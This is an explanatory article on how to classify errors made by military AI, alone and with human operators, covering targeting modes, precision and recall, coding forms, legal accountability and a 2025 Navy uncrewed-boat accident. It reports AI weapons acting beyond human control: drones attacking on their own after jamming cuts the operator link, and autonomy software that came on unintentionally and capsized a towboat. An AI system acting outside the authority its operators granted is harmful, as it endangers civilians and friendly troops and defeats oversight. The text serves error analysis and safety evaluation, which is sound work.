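# Classifying the errors of combat AI, acting alone and with a human operator

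## Combat AI and the ways people work with it

Combat AI is software that detects, recommends, selects or attacks targets in military operations. Developers train some of it on examples (machine learning) and write the rest by hand as rules. Both kinds make mistakes, and so do the people who work with them. Classifying these mistakes means sorting them by what went wrong and by whether the fault arose in the machine, the person or the way they worked together. A military can use the classification to decide what to fix after an attack goes wrong and how much a weapon may do with nobody watching it.

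### Kinds of combat AI

The label "combat AI" covers machines that have little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sorted military systems by what they do and argued that a criticism of one kind will not always hold for another. The same caution applies to errors, since hardly any fix for a drone that steers into the wrong truck would also work for a program that writes a misleading summary.

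Target recognition is the most basic kind of combat AI. The software takes an image from a camera or another sensor and reports which objects resemble those it was trained to find. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026), military analyst Oleksii Hetman said that the computer compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A trained neural network actually stores numbers tuned on the examples, not the pictures themselves, but it still finds what looks like them. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered unencrypted object-recognition code and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks on board, from a drone's wreckage. The find is good evidence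 that the drone could recognise objects, but weaker evidence that no person had picked the target, because a drone that only finishes an attack begun by an operator can carry much the same equipment.

With terminal guidance, the operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack. The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, works this way, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relayed a Business Insider report in August 2026. Russian jamming can cut the drone's link to its operator, and so can a steep dive, which swings the antenna away from the satellite. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes the same division of labour, in which pilots still fly the drones by hand and neural networks recognise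 objects and steer the final part.

Automated air defence has to work faster because its targets are in flight. The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes an interceptor drone, Blaze, that detects and tracks targets automatically but leaves the decision to fire to a person, as 24tv.ua reported in *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый*. In the same article, Ukraine's defence ministry claims that existing technology automates up to 95% of the cycle of intercepting a drone, leaving the operator only to designate the target. That figure is easy to misread, because the operator's small share of the work includes choosing what to destroy.

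Further from the front, decision-support software gathers reports from many sensors and suggests where to look or what to strike. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s, at first in the form of elaborate decision trees. A current example is MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir. According to Wood and colleagues, its vision models detect and track vehicles and structures, other models search text for hostile actors and their locations, and the software notifies an operator when a condition set by the user is met. A condition such as "armoured vehicles near this bridge" would in effect produce a list of candidate targets. Analysts can also use MetaConstellation as a chatbot, typing questions in plain English to get more detail on a recommendation or to clarify an output. A chatbot's errors are errors in what it tells the user, so a wrong answer about whether civilians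 use a road does no direct harm but may lead to an attack. Most of these descriptions rest on Palantir's own claims, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it.

### From sensing to attack

Each of these products performs part of the same sequence. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides it into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The American colonel John Boyd introduced this scheme to describe decision-making.

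An armed drone that searches for armoured vehicles, for example, has a camera, a small computer running a recognition model, a warhead, and a radio link that carries video to an operator and commands back to the drone.

- **Observe.** The camera turns light into a digital image.
- **Orient.** The recognition model draws a box around every object that resembles an armoured vehicle and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.8 counts as a detection.
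- **Decide.** The software discards detections outside the assigned search area, ranks the rest and proposes one as a target. That proposal is a nomination.
- **Act.** The drone flies at the object and detonates.

Observing and acting involve the physical world, while orienting and deciding happen entirely in software. The Department of Defense warns testers that noise, delay or bad calibration in one step can grow into a serious problem in later steps. If dust on the lens blurs an image, the model may give a tractor a target score of 0.85, and the warhead can then hit the farmer even if the ranking and steering work perfectly. An error can arise in sensing, perception, reasoning, selection or execution, and investigators can't tell from the crater alone which stage failed.

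A weapon that uses AI in this sequence may operate with a lot of freedom or very little. The Department uses "autonomy" to mean that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to carry out that task. A drone with an excellent recognition model may be allowed only to show its detections to a person.

### Approval, supervised and autonomous modes

The Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the machine makes recommendations and a person must approve or reject them. With a human on the loop, the machine runs while a person monitors it and intervenes only when necessary. With a human out of the loop, the machine operates without oversight. In plainer terms, these are approval mode, supervised mode and autonomous mode.

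| Mode | The model detects an armoured vehicle | The operator does nothing | The object is really a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The drone circles and sends the operator a picture and a nomination | No attack | The drone attacks only if the operator also makes a mistake |
| Supervised | The drone announces an attack and starts a ten-second countdown | The attack goes ahead | The operator has ten seconds to notice and cancel |
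| Autonomous | The drone attacks | The attack goes ahead | The drone hits the tractor |

Approval and supervision can look alike on an organisation chart, since both have a trained person at a screen. But if that person is distracted, unsure or busy with another drone, a system that needs approval waits, while a supervised one can go ahead. The pressure to move down the table comes partly from the wish to have each operator control more machines at once, which a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics said autonomous functions make possible, according to 24tv.ua.

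In either of the first two modes, the operator can act only through the interface, the screens and controls that connect a person to the machine. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that interfaces let a person monitor a system, adjust its settings, shut it down or take manual control. A distant operator also sees the place under attack only through the interface. If the picture is small or delayed, a competent person may approve a target that anyone standing nearby would have ruled out.

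US policy instead groups supervised and autonomous modes together. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Puscas similarly argues that a weapon that finds a target and presents it to a person for a decision is not autonomous as such, however sophisticated its recognition software.

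One machine can operate in several modes during a single mission. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a driverless ground vehicle that navigates clear roads alone, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, calls a remote operator to guide it past the crew, and then resumes by itself. The department asks testers to examine the switches between modes as well as the modes themselves, including cases where the design expects a human to step in and nobody does.

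In that example the vehicle requests help and a person provides it, whereas jamming cuts the person off at a time the enemy chooses. The result depends on the mode and on a setting that somebody chose before take-off. If the armoured-vehicle drone loses its link in approval mode, no approval can reach it, and it will not attack unless its designers gave it some other instruction. The same jamming is more dangerous in supervised mode. Unless the software stops the attack when the link is lost, the drone starts its countdown, receives no cancellation and attacks, so it is in effect operating in autonomous mode even though nobody chose that.

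Designers can make a drone that loses its link fly home, finish an attack on a target the operator has already marked, or search for its own targets. The Hornet takes the second approach, steering itself to a target that a person has chosen. An expert interviewed by UNN described the third, in which the operator guides the drone to an area and it searches there alone after contact breaks. He also raised the objection that a system error might occur during a 200-kilometre solo flight, and the drone could then threaten friendly forces or civilians.

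Published accounts often fail to distinguish these options clearly. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that, according to Ukraine, some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. 24tv.ua, drawing on the same Business Insider report as UNIAN, wrote that the drones struck assigned targets. The drones carried out human choices if planners had assigned each one a particular aircraft, but they made the final selection themselves if the warheads responded to anything that looked like a bomber. An evaluator would need to know which happened before classifying any miss. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now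 an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all the systems now in the field keep a person substantially involved, especially in choosing the target. This is one person's account from one side of the war, and the Russian wreck that Katola reported on may be an exception.

### False positives and false negatives

In a false positive, the AI reports something that is not there, as when a drone marks a tractor as an armoured vehicle. In a false negative, it fails to report something that is there. For example, a tank passes under the drone's camera and the drone marks nothing.

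Suppose the drone photographs 1,000 objects, of which 50 are armoured vehicles. It marks 60 objects, and 40 of those are armoured vehicles. The other 20 are false positives, and the 10 armoured vehicles it missed are false negatives. The glossary in the Department's guidebook has no entry for either term, but it defines three measures that depend on them. Accuracy is the share of all the model's calls that were correct, 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of marked objects that were marked correctly, 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model found, 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the drone attacked everything it marked, it would hit something other than an armoured vehicle one time in three, despite its 97% accuracy.

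Raising the detection threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove some of the false positives but usually add false negatives. Error rates also change with the weather. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a machine with 90% accuracy over all its tests. An operator might take this to mean that it works nine times in ten, but in poor visibility it might fail every time.

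A false positive does not always lead to a wrong engagement, which is an attack on something that is not a valid target. If the recognition model mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the operator can reject it and prevent the attack. A wrong engagement can also happen without a false positive. The model is right to mark a friendly tank as an armoured vehicle, but an attack on it is a wrong engagement. A missed engagement, where a valid target escapes, can happen either because the model overlooks a tank or because the operator rejects the model's correct nomination.

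### Errors, failures and hazards

In everyday speech, people use "error", "failure" and "hazard" loosely, and the guidebook's glossary defines none of them. An error is a wrong output or decision. A failure occurs when the system, or the team of person and machine, does not do its job. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm.

An error does not always cause a failure. Brookings describes a computer-vision system that confuses two buildings and designates the wrong one for an airstrike. That building happens to contain enemy fighters too, so the mission succeeds and the operators may never learn of the error. If they don't, they will trust the system more than they should the next time they use it. A failure can also occur without any error of judgement, as when a drone runs out of battery before reaching a tank that the model recognised and the operator approved as a target.

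Hazards arise before anyone is harmed. Suppose a drone has lost its link, has permission to search alone, and is circling an area that a friendly column is about to enter. This is dangerous even though the model has not yet produced a wrong output and the drone may run out of fuel before the column arrives. A record that begins with the first casualty will leave this hazard out.

Suppose that the drone, in supervised mode, does hit the tractor. The model made a false positive and the operator did not cancel, but that description doesn't explain how to prevent the next error. The training images may have contained no farm machinery, or the screen may have shown a picture too small to tell wheels from tracks. The operator may have had six drones to watch, with three countdowns running. Or the commander may have been wrong to allow countdowns at all over farmland at harvest time. Brookings makes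 the general point that a team can fail through one of its members or through the interaction between them, and the repairs have little in common. Retraining the model, for example, would do nothing for an overloaded operator. The question after an attack goes wrong is therefore whether to change the machine, the interface, the operator's task, or the permission to act alone.

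## Deciding what counts as an error and how to label it

Someone has to decide whether an error happened before anyone can choose between retraining the model and changing the operator's task. That decision depends on what the drone should have done, and two people watching the same video can disagree about that.

### Writing the rules before the test

Evaluators should write down what counts as an error before they see any results. Otherwise, people who built the drone or need it in service soon can excuse each bad result, for example by saying that the light was poor or the tractor was an odd colour. Each excuse may be fair, but together they can remove most of the errors from the count.

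Good rules are hard to write. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a behaviour can be desirable in some circumstances and undesirable in others, so requirements must state both the possible actions and when each one is correct. In its example, a robot arm is required not to touch objects but also to grasp a tool, which is an object. Rules for the armoured-vehicle drone can contradict each other in the same way. "Attack armoured vehicles" conflicts with "never attack where people are present" because tanks have crews. A usable rule specifies the kind of object, the area, the hours, the people whose presence forbids an attack, and who has given permission to fire. A valid target is then an object that the rules in force allow the weapon to attack.

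The definition of an error should include permission, because attacking a legitimate target without it is also an error. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a drone that patrols during a crisis and attacks an otherwise legitimate enemy target when its operators did not intend any engagement. Such an attack could start a war.

Exclusions can change the count as much as definitions do. Under *MIL-C-45978A (AR)*, a US military specification, scorers work through a series of questions about each malfunction. They do not count it as a failure if somebody departed from the procedures in the manual, or if the cause was abuse, an accident or unrealistic operating conditions. That makes sense for a buyer who wants to know whether the equipment is sound, but it would hide much of what an evaluator of a human-machine team needs to find. If half the operators in a trial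 skip a zoom check because it takes too long, and then approve tractors as targets, those errors do not count against the drone. Evaluators can keep the exclusion for the machine if they count the same errors against the team.

The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising metrics as testing goes on, because technical measures may not track performance in operations. This is a reason not to fix the rules too firmly. Evaluators can revise the rules and still keep the benefit of setting them in advance if they date each version and rescore the old recordings after every change. Without rescoring, a looser rule will make the drone appear to have improved. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), already advises against pooling data from different test events into one average, and this advice matters even more when the events had different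 rules.

### Building the reference standard

To apply the rules, an evaluator needs a reference standard, the best available account of what was really there. On a test range, the evaluators create it themselves. They might park twelve armoured vehicles, eight tractors and four inflatable decoys at surveyed positions, put satellite trackers on anything that moves, and log when each object enters the camera's view. The clocks on the drone, the trackers and the operator's screen have to agree, or a correct nomination of a moving tank can look like a false positive. The evaluators also record each object's status, since a friendly tank and an enemy tank may look identical from above.

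Developers must not know the test answers, so under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers keep an independent dataset that shares no items with the development data and withhold it from the developers. The dataset must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, so that a model gains nothing from having learned to recognise the eight tractors on one particular range. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it gives testers no procedure for scoring a chatbot that answers questions about targets.

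In combat, no survey records which vehicles were present. An exploding drone destroys its own camera, and the wreck of its target may lie behind enemy lines for months. One side may report a destroyed command vehicle and the other a burnt-out farm truck, and both have reasons to lie. Attacks on friendly forces are often the easiest to establish, because the victims' own side knows who is missing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. The Royal Air Force could investigate because it knew which aircraft and crew it had lost. The death of a farmer in enemy territory may never be investigated. Missed engagements are even harder to find, because if neither the model nor the operator detected a tank, the log contains nothing to prompt a search.

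Evaluators need a label for events they cannot settle. Suppose they examine 100 attacks, confirm that 60 hit valid targets and 10 did not, and cannot decide about the other 30. The rate of wrong engagements is between 10% and 40%. If they drop the 30 unresolved attacks, they get 10 out of 70, or 14%, which is correct only if the unresolved attacks had the same rate of wrong engagements as the resolved ones.

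### Scoring the hard cases

Some events are hard to classify under the rules even when everyone agrees on the facts. If the drone hits a tank because the model responded to the tracks in the snow behind it, the evaluator should record both a correct engagement and a perception error, because the model may next target a snowplough that leaves tracks. The airstrike on the wrong building that happened to contain enemy fighters also needs two entries, one for the outcome and one for the error.

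Video of the strike will not reveal this kind of error, so testers need what the Department of Defense calls cognitive instrumentation: logs of the sensor readings, the machine's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to its decision. The logs can help them distinguish a coding mistake from a faulty sensor or sparse training data, although the Department concedes that they may not be enough to explain an AI component. The model's own confidence score is a poor substitute for these logs. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy lines.

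A correct nomination that reaches the operator after the tank has driven into a forest is a missed engagement. To score it, the evaluator needs a deadline set in advance, such as 30 seconds from the tank's first appearance in the open. Timestamps then show whether the delay came from the software, which might take 25 seconds to produce the nomination, or from approval, where the picture might wait 25 seconds on the screen of an operator with five other drones to watch. In the second case, a faster processor would barely help.

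Now suppose the tank is real and hostile but is parked beside a full school bus. The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy, which Scharre quotes, counts both unacceptable collateral damage and hitting the wrong object as forms of "unintended engagement". Separating the two is better because they need different fixes. The model identified the tank correctly, and training it on more pictures of tanks would not help it detect a bus. This event should have its own outcome label, "valid target, excessive expected harm". The label depends on what the team knew or should have known before the attack. If the bus came around a corner one second before impact, the deaths would make the event severe but would not be enough to justify this label.

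Some errors cause no harm only because of luck. If a drone dives at a tractor and its warhead fails to explode, the farmer is unharmed and no casualty is recorded, but the drone still attacked the wrong target. The evaluator should grade the error by what would have happened if the warhead had worked. *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes a precedent from reliability engineering, in which reviewers rate each fault from 1 to 3 by its effect on the mission and give no credit for redundancy, meaning backup equipment that could take over. A dud warhead deserves even less credit than a backup, because nobody planned it.

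A cancelled attack differs from a dud. If the operator stops the dive with four seconds left, the team has done its job, and the same safeguard may work again. The model's mistake was equally dangerous in both cases and gets the same grade, but the record should show whether a dud or a person prevented the harm.

Finally, a drone can work exactly as designed but be sent to the wrong place. If an operator types the wrong coordinates, the drone may find and destroy an armoured vehicle belonging to a neighbouring friendly battalion. *MIL-C-45978A (AR)* would probably attribute this to the operator and not count it as an equipment failure. Scharre defines a failure as a system no longer behaving as its operator intended, which arguably includes the typing mistake. But his definition leaves out the case where a commander enters the coordinates he meant to, relying on bad intelligence. Both attacks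 are wrong engagements that arose at tasking, the point where a person gives the machine its mission, but their causes differ. If the software accepted coordinates inside a friendly area without a warning, that is a second cause, which engineers can fix.

### Technical error and unlawful conduct

A technical error and a crime can each occur without the other. An operator who approves an attack on a tractor, honestly believing it to be a tank, has made a mistake that courts would not normally treat as a war crime. A commander who sends a working drone at a vehicle he knows to be an ambulance has probably committed one. A prosecutor has to prove a prohibited act (*actus reus*), a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*) and a causal link to the harm, and error rates alone cannot establish what anyone knew or intended.

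Legal scholars disagree about how far an error can be attributed to the person or the machine. Kevin Jon Heller has argued that autonomous weapons systems (AWS) would identify targets more accurately than people do, and that their accidents should be no more of a legal concern than soldiers' honest mistakes. Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the comparison is misconceived because militaries mostly use AI in combination with people. People label the training data and decide what a target looks like, and the software then influences which targets other people consider. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individuals as targets. A source told +972 Magazine that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male.

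Bo argues that errors in such an arrangement are linked and that some are "forced", Jonathan Kwik's term for a human error that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. She adds that states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no baseline for comparison. The Department of Defense partly supports her point, recommending human performance standards as a benchmark for autonomous systems but admitting that suitable standards may not exist.

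This argument rules out a single verdict of human or machine error, but not the rest of the classification. In the tractor attack in supervised mode, the model gave the tractor a score of 0.85, the screen showed a tiny picture, and the operator let the ten-second countdown run out. Bo is right that "machine error or human error?" has no good answer here. Yet an evaluator can still establish that the drone hit a tractor in supervised mode, that the harm was grave, and that the model's false positive came before the operator's failure to cancel. Labels for mode, outcome, place and severity are still valid because they describe what happened and when. The label for cause is valid only if it allows several entries.

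The mode label also needs care, because a system nominally in approval mode is close to autonomous in practice when the operator takes 20 seconds to approve a target and checks only the target's sex. Evaluators should therefore log how long each approval took and how many nominations the operator rejected.

An experiment can also reveal some forced errors. An evaluator can show twenty other trained operators the same screen, with the same countdown and workload. If eighteen let the attack go ahead, the design all but forced the error, and disciplining the original operator would achieve little. If only two do, the original operator's training or fatigue deserves a closer look. A replay can't reproduce the fear or exhaustion of combat, but it is much better evidence than an argument about who was responsible.

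Bo's case is strongest on blame. She points to research on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but pilots remained responsible for accidents. The entry "operator did not cancel" could likewise leave a drone crew with the blame if a prosecutor read it without the rest of the record. Coders should record facts and refer possible violations to lawyers, who can ask what the operator knew and what the commander had been told. Bo found that no court had yet tried a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting, so nobody knows how judges would use such records. She also claims that systems like Lavender have even more potential for error than autonomous weapons because of their speed and scale, but she gives no error rates. One way to test this would be to sort error records by whether the AI acted alone or with an operator.

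### A coding form with five fields

The form below combines these decisions, using the example of a drone in supervised mode that loses its link because of jamming, dives at a tractor and fails to explode.

| Field | What the coder enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The mode the commander set, and the mode in effect at the time | Set to supervised; autonomous in effect once the link failed |
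| Outcome | Correct engagement, correct restraint, wrong engagement, missed engagement, valid target with excessive expected harm, or unresolved; if something stopped the attack, what it was | Wrong engagement, stopped by a dud warhead |
| Place | Each machine stage (sensing, perception, reasoning, selection, execution) or point of interaction (tasking, display, approval, supervision, handover) where something went wrong, in order of time | Supervision (link lost), perception (tractor marked as armour), execution (dud) |
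| Cause | Every cause the evidence supports, marked as established or suspected, and as known or unknown before the mission | Jamming (established, known); no instruction to abort on losing the link (established, known); no farm machinery in the training images (suspected, unknown) |
| Severity | A grade for the worst credible result, with the actual harm beside it | Grade 3; nobody hurt |

For the cause field, coders can start from an existing list. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, reproduces 31 root causes in eight groups, ranging from mislabelled training data to a pace of events that overwhelms both person and machine. Coders can also record whether anyone knew of the cause beforehand, which the list doesn't cover. Arthur Holland Michel, quoted by Brookings,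 wants failure schemes to separate known problems from unsuspected ones. The distinction also matters in law, because Bo expects criminal cases to depend increasingly on whether users could foresee the risk.

Three grades of severity are enough for most purposes. Grade 1 is a nuisance, such as a false detection that the software discards by itself. Grade 2 is a serious loss to the mission, such as a tank that escapes. Grade 3 covers any error that could kill civilians or friendly troops, or start a fight that nobody ordered.

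Coders should grade a machine error as if no operator were there to catch it. Navy practice can conflict with this rule. Nagy and Miller explain that a weapon function gets a lower criticality rating if a person is involved in it, and that it can then skip the detailed code check, a check that is impractical for machine learning anyway. So a developer could make a doubtful model look safer by adding an "approve" button that a tired operator presses every time.

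### Checking that two coders agree

Two people should fill in the form separately, from the same evidence, without seeing each other's answers. Where possible they should code the place of the error before they learn how many people died, because a terrible result makes every earlier decision look careless. Some of their agreement will be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

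κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of events on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 errors first arose in the machine or at a point of interaction. They agree on the machine for 50 errors and on interaction for 30, and they split on the other 20, each choosing the machine for ten. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder chose the machine 60% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, well below the observed agreement.

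Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare. Suppose two coders review 100 attacks. Both label the same 94 as correct and the same 2 as wrong engagements, and each labels 2 more as wrong that the other labels as correct. They agree on 96% of the attacks, but kappa is only 0.48. Kappa is more informative here because the coders agreed on only two of the six attacks that at least one of them labeled as wrong.

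Since an event can have several causes, the evaluator should calculate kappa separately for each cause, coded as present or absent. For severity, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between grades 1 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. A low kappa usually means the rules are vague, and the evaluator should then rewrite them and have the events coded again. A third person can settle the remaining disputes, but the evaluator should keep the coders' original answers. Even when kappa is high, both coders may be wrong, for example because they trusted the same mistaken report about what the drone hit.

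### What a single list hides

Nagy and Miller sort AI failures into three categories, which they credit to Faria: the system produces a faulty or poor recommendation, something goes wrong in how people operate it, or an adversary attacks it. The short list is easy to remember and use, and it makes safety reviewers think about operators and enemies as well as software.

Coders who have to choose one category for each error can disagree. Suppose the enemy feeds false data to a drone, the model marks a bus as an armoured vehicle, and the operator approves the attack because the model has been right all week. This case involves sabotage, a faulty recommendation and over-reliance. One coder might choose sabotage and another over-reliance, so a yearly total of sabotage cases would depend partly on who did the coding. The categories overlap because some describe what went wrong and others describe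 why. A faulty recommendation is something that went wrong at a particular place, while sabotage is a reason it went wrong. The paper lists over-reliance twice, once as a way of failing and once as a root cause.

The three categories also leave out the drone's operating mode and the severity of the error. A false nomination would count as a faulty recommendation whether an operator rejected it in approval mode or it led to a family's death in autonomous mode. A commander could not tell from the totals whether the drone was safe with approval and dangerous without it.

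Besides using the three categories, Nagy and Miller combine the root causes with the functions of a weapon, from transport to detonation. They multiply 31 causes by at least 15 functions to get 465 possible failures to assess. This total assumes that each failure has only one cause. The 31 causes also form 465 possible pairs, so allowing two causes at once would add 6,975 combinations across 15 functions. No test programme could work through them all, but a coder has to record only the combinations that occur.

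## Classifying errors the machine makes alone

To fill in the form's "place" field, a coder has to work out where in the machine an error began. If a drone hits a tractor, the camera may have sent a blurred image, the model may have mislabelled a clear one, or the drone may have aimed at a tank and missed.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, divided a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They prefer "select" to "decide" for the last step because software also makes earlier decisions, such as whether part of an image contains an object and what kind. The sensor can fail before perception, and the motors or warhead can fail after selection, so the full list has five stages.

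| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light and satellite-navigation signals | Images, each with a time and a position |
| Perception | Images | Boxes around objects, each with a label, a score and a location |
| Reasoning | Boxes, map, search area, friendly positions | Which boxes show the same vehicle, where it is heading, whether it is inside the search area |
| Selection | Those conclusions and the mission's priorities | An action: nominate, attack, keep searching or fly home |
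| Execution | The chosen action | Movement, detonation, messages to the operator |

The software stores its current description of the drone and its surroundings in a database called the world model. Perception, reasoning and selection all use this database.

### Sensing and perception

A sensing error is a bad measurement. For example, dust blurs the image, low sun washes it out, or the camera freezes and keeps sending the same frame while the drone flies. To prove a sensing error, the evaluator needs the raw images, saved before any other software changes them, along with the camera's settings and timestamps. A frozen camera shows up as a run of identical images with different times.

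Sensing errors are easy to mistake for perception errors, because in both cases the model may fail to mark a tank. Looking at the saved image helps, but a person may recognize a tank in a blurred image that the model was never built to handle. A better check, at least on a test range, is to film the same scene with a clean second camera and run the same model on that footage. If the model now marks the tank, the drone's camera was at fault.

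Coders can also make the opposite mistake and classify a perception error as a sensor problem. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a robot whose camera, trained for desert glare, misinterprets a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. If the camera recorded the light accurately, this is a perception error that a better camera would not fix, though many people would call it a camera problem.

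Perception software can give an object the wrong label or position, miss it, or report two objects as one. People tend to underestimate how hard perception is. A person who says "I see a brown dog" is unaware of the processing behind it, as Sparrow and colleagues point out, whereas developers have to build every step a machine needs to turn sensor voltages into the detection of a dog 12 metres away. In October 2020, according to Popular Science, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the demonstration video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a parking lot as identical targets.

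To prove a perception error, the evaluator compares the saved boxes, labels and scores with the reference standard. This can be difficult because a machine's world model may look nothing like a person's description of the scene. If the software stores the scene as a grid of numbers, someone has to translate them into "tank at the crossroads" before anyone can check them, and the translation may be wrong. Evaluators also have to decide which details matter. A 30-metre error in a tank's position matters little in a search, but it could put the tank on the wrong side of a boundary with friendly troops.

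### Reasoning and the world model

Reasoning software combines the detections with everything else in the world model. Suppose a tank drives into a barn and a tractor drives out a minute later. The recognition model labels both correctly, but the tracking software treats them as one vehicle and keeps the first label, so the drone attacks the tractor as a tank. From outside, this looks like a perception error. But the saved labels are "tractor" in every frame after the barn, so retraining the recognition model wouldn't fix the error.

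Sparrow and colleagues discuss a similar case, the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian during a test in 2018. Early reports suggested the car had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action. The software might have mistaken the person for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where the person was relative to the road. Either would be a perception error. It might have predicted the pedestrian would be out of the way before the car arrived, which would be a reasoning error. Or it might have identified the danger correctly but left the response to the safety driver, because Uber's designers knew it raised many false alarms. Investigators had not finished when the paper came out, and these explanations are only illustrations. To choose between them, an investigator would need a record of the car's world model before, during and after the crash.

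The paper also separates incorrect world models, which contradict the facts, from incomplete ones, which lack something the software needs even though every entry may be true. A self-driving car that decides how to brake using only the grip of its wheels may also need the temperature or the recent weather to brake well on ice. Information can also be too coarse to help. Knowing that it rained in the past week is much less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour.

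If the drone's database puts a friendly tank in the wrong village, its world model is incorrect. If the database has no place for friendly positions, the model is incomplete, and the drone may attack any friendly tank it finds, even if the rest of the software works well. Coders can easily overlook an incomplete model because they may find no false entry when they compare the log with the reference standard. They have to ask what information the drone would have needed to act correctly. An incomplete model may also cost more to fix, since supplying a missing kind of information can require a new sensor or radio link.

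### Selection and execution

A selection error is a choice that conflicts with the mission's goals even though the world model is complete and correct. Suppose the drone finds an enemy tank with a score of 0.85 and a burnt-out hull with a score of 0.95, and its world model correctly lists the hull as already destroyed. If the software ranks targets by score alone, it picks the hull. It would make the same choice if it had failed to work out that the hull was destroyed, but that would be a reasoning error. The evaluator therefore needs a record of every option, its rank and the priorities in force. The final choice alone would not show whether the software ranked the tank second or never considered it.

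Planning software can make the same kinds of error much faster. In September 2025, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* described an exercise called DASH-2, in which AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. A plan that sent an aircraft beyond its range, for example, would be a reasoning error if the software had miscalculated the distance, and a selection error if it had the right distance and proposed the plan anyway. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a study of air and missile defence, adds another selection error, in which an AI chooses the wrong action because another AI disagrees with it.

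An execution error occurs when the chosen action does not have the intended physical result. For example, the drone selects a tank, but a gust pushes it into a farmhouse. Selection and execution errors can both cause a strike in the wrong place, so the evaluator needs a log of the intended aim point and the drone's actual path. The log may not be enough, because the error may have started earlier, in perception. Popular Science describes an algorithm that gets a distance wrong and so shifts a machine gun's crosshair from a tank to playground equipment, even though the gun moves exactly as commanded.

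Air-defence systems also have to assess whether they destroyed the target, and Cruz and colleagues treat this as a separate step. In the five-stage scheme, wrongly recording a missile as destroyed is a perception or reasoning error at the start of the system's next cycle. A drone that blows itself up has no next cycle in which to make this assessment, so someone else has to find out what it hit.

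### The boat that capsized its tug

On 23 June 2025, an uncrewed US Navy boat overturned the support boat that was towing it out of a Californian harbour. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident. A Navy spokesperson told the site that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

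Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the fullest account, which Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. Crews were supposed to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea, but one boat's came on while it was still under tow. The software required the boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects. The boat sped off with the rope still attached, zigzagged in front of the towboat and capsized it. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control, fell into the water. The uncrewed boat then turned and came towards him at speed, and another captain put his own boat in between. The incident took three minutes, and the towboat's captain escaped serious injury.

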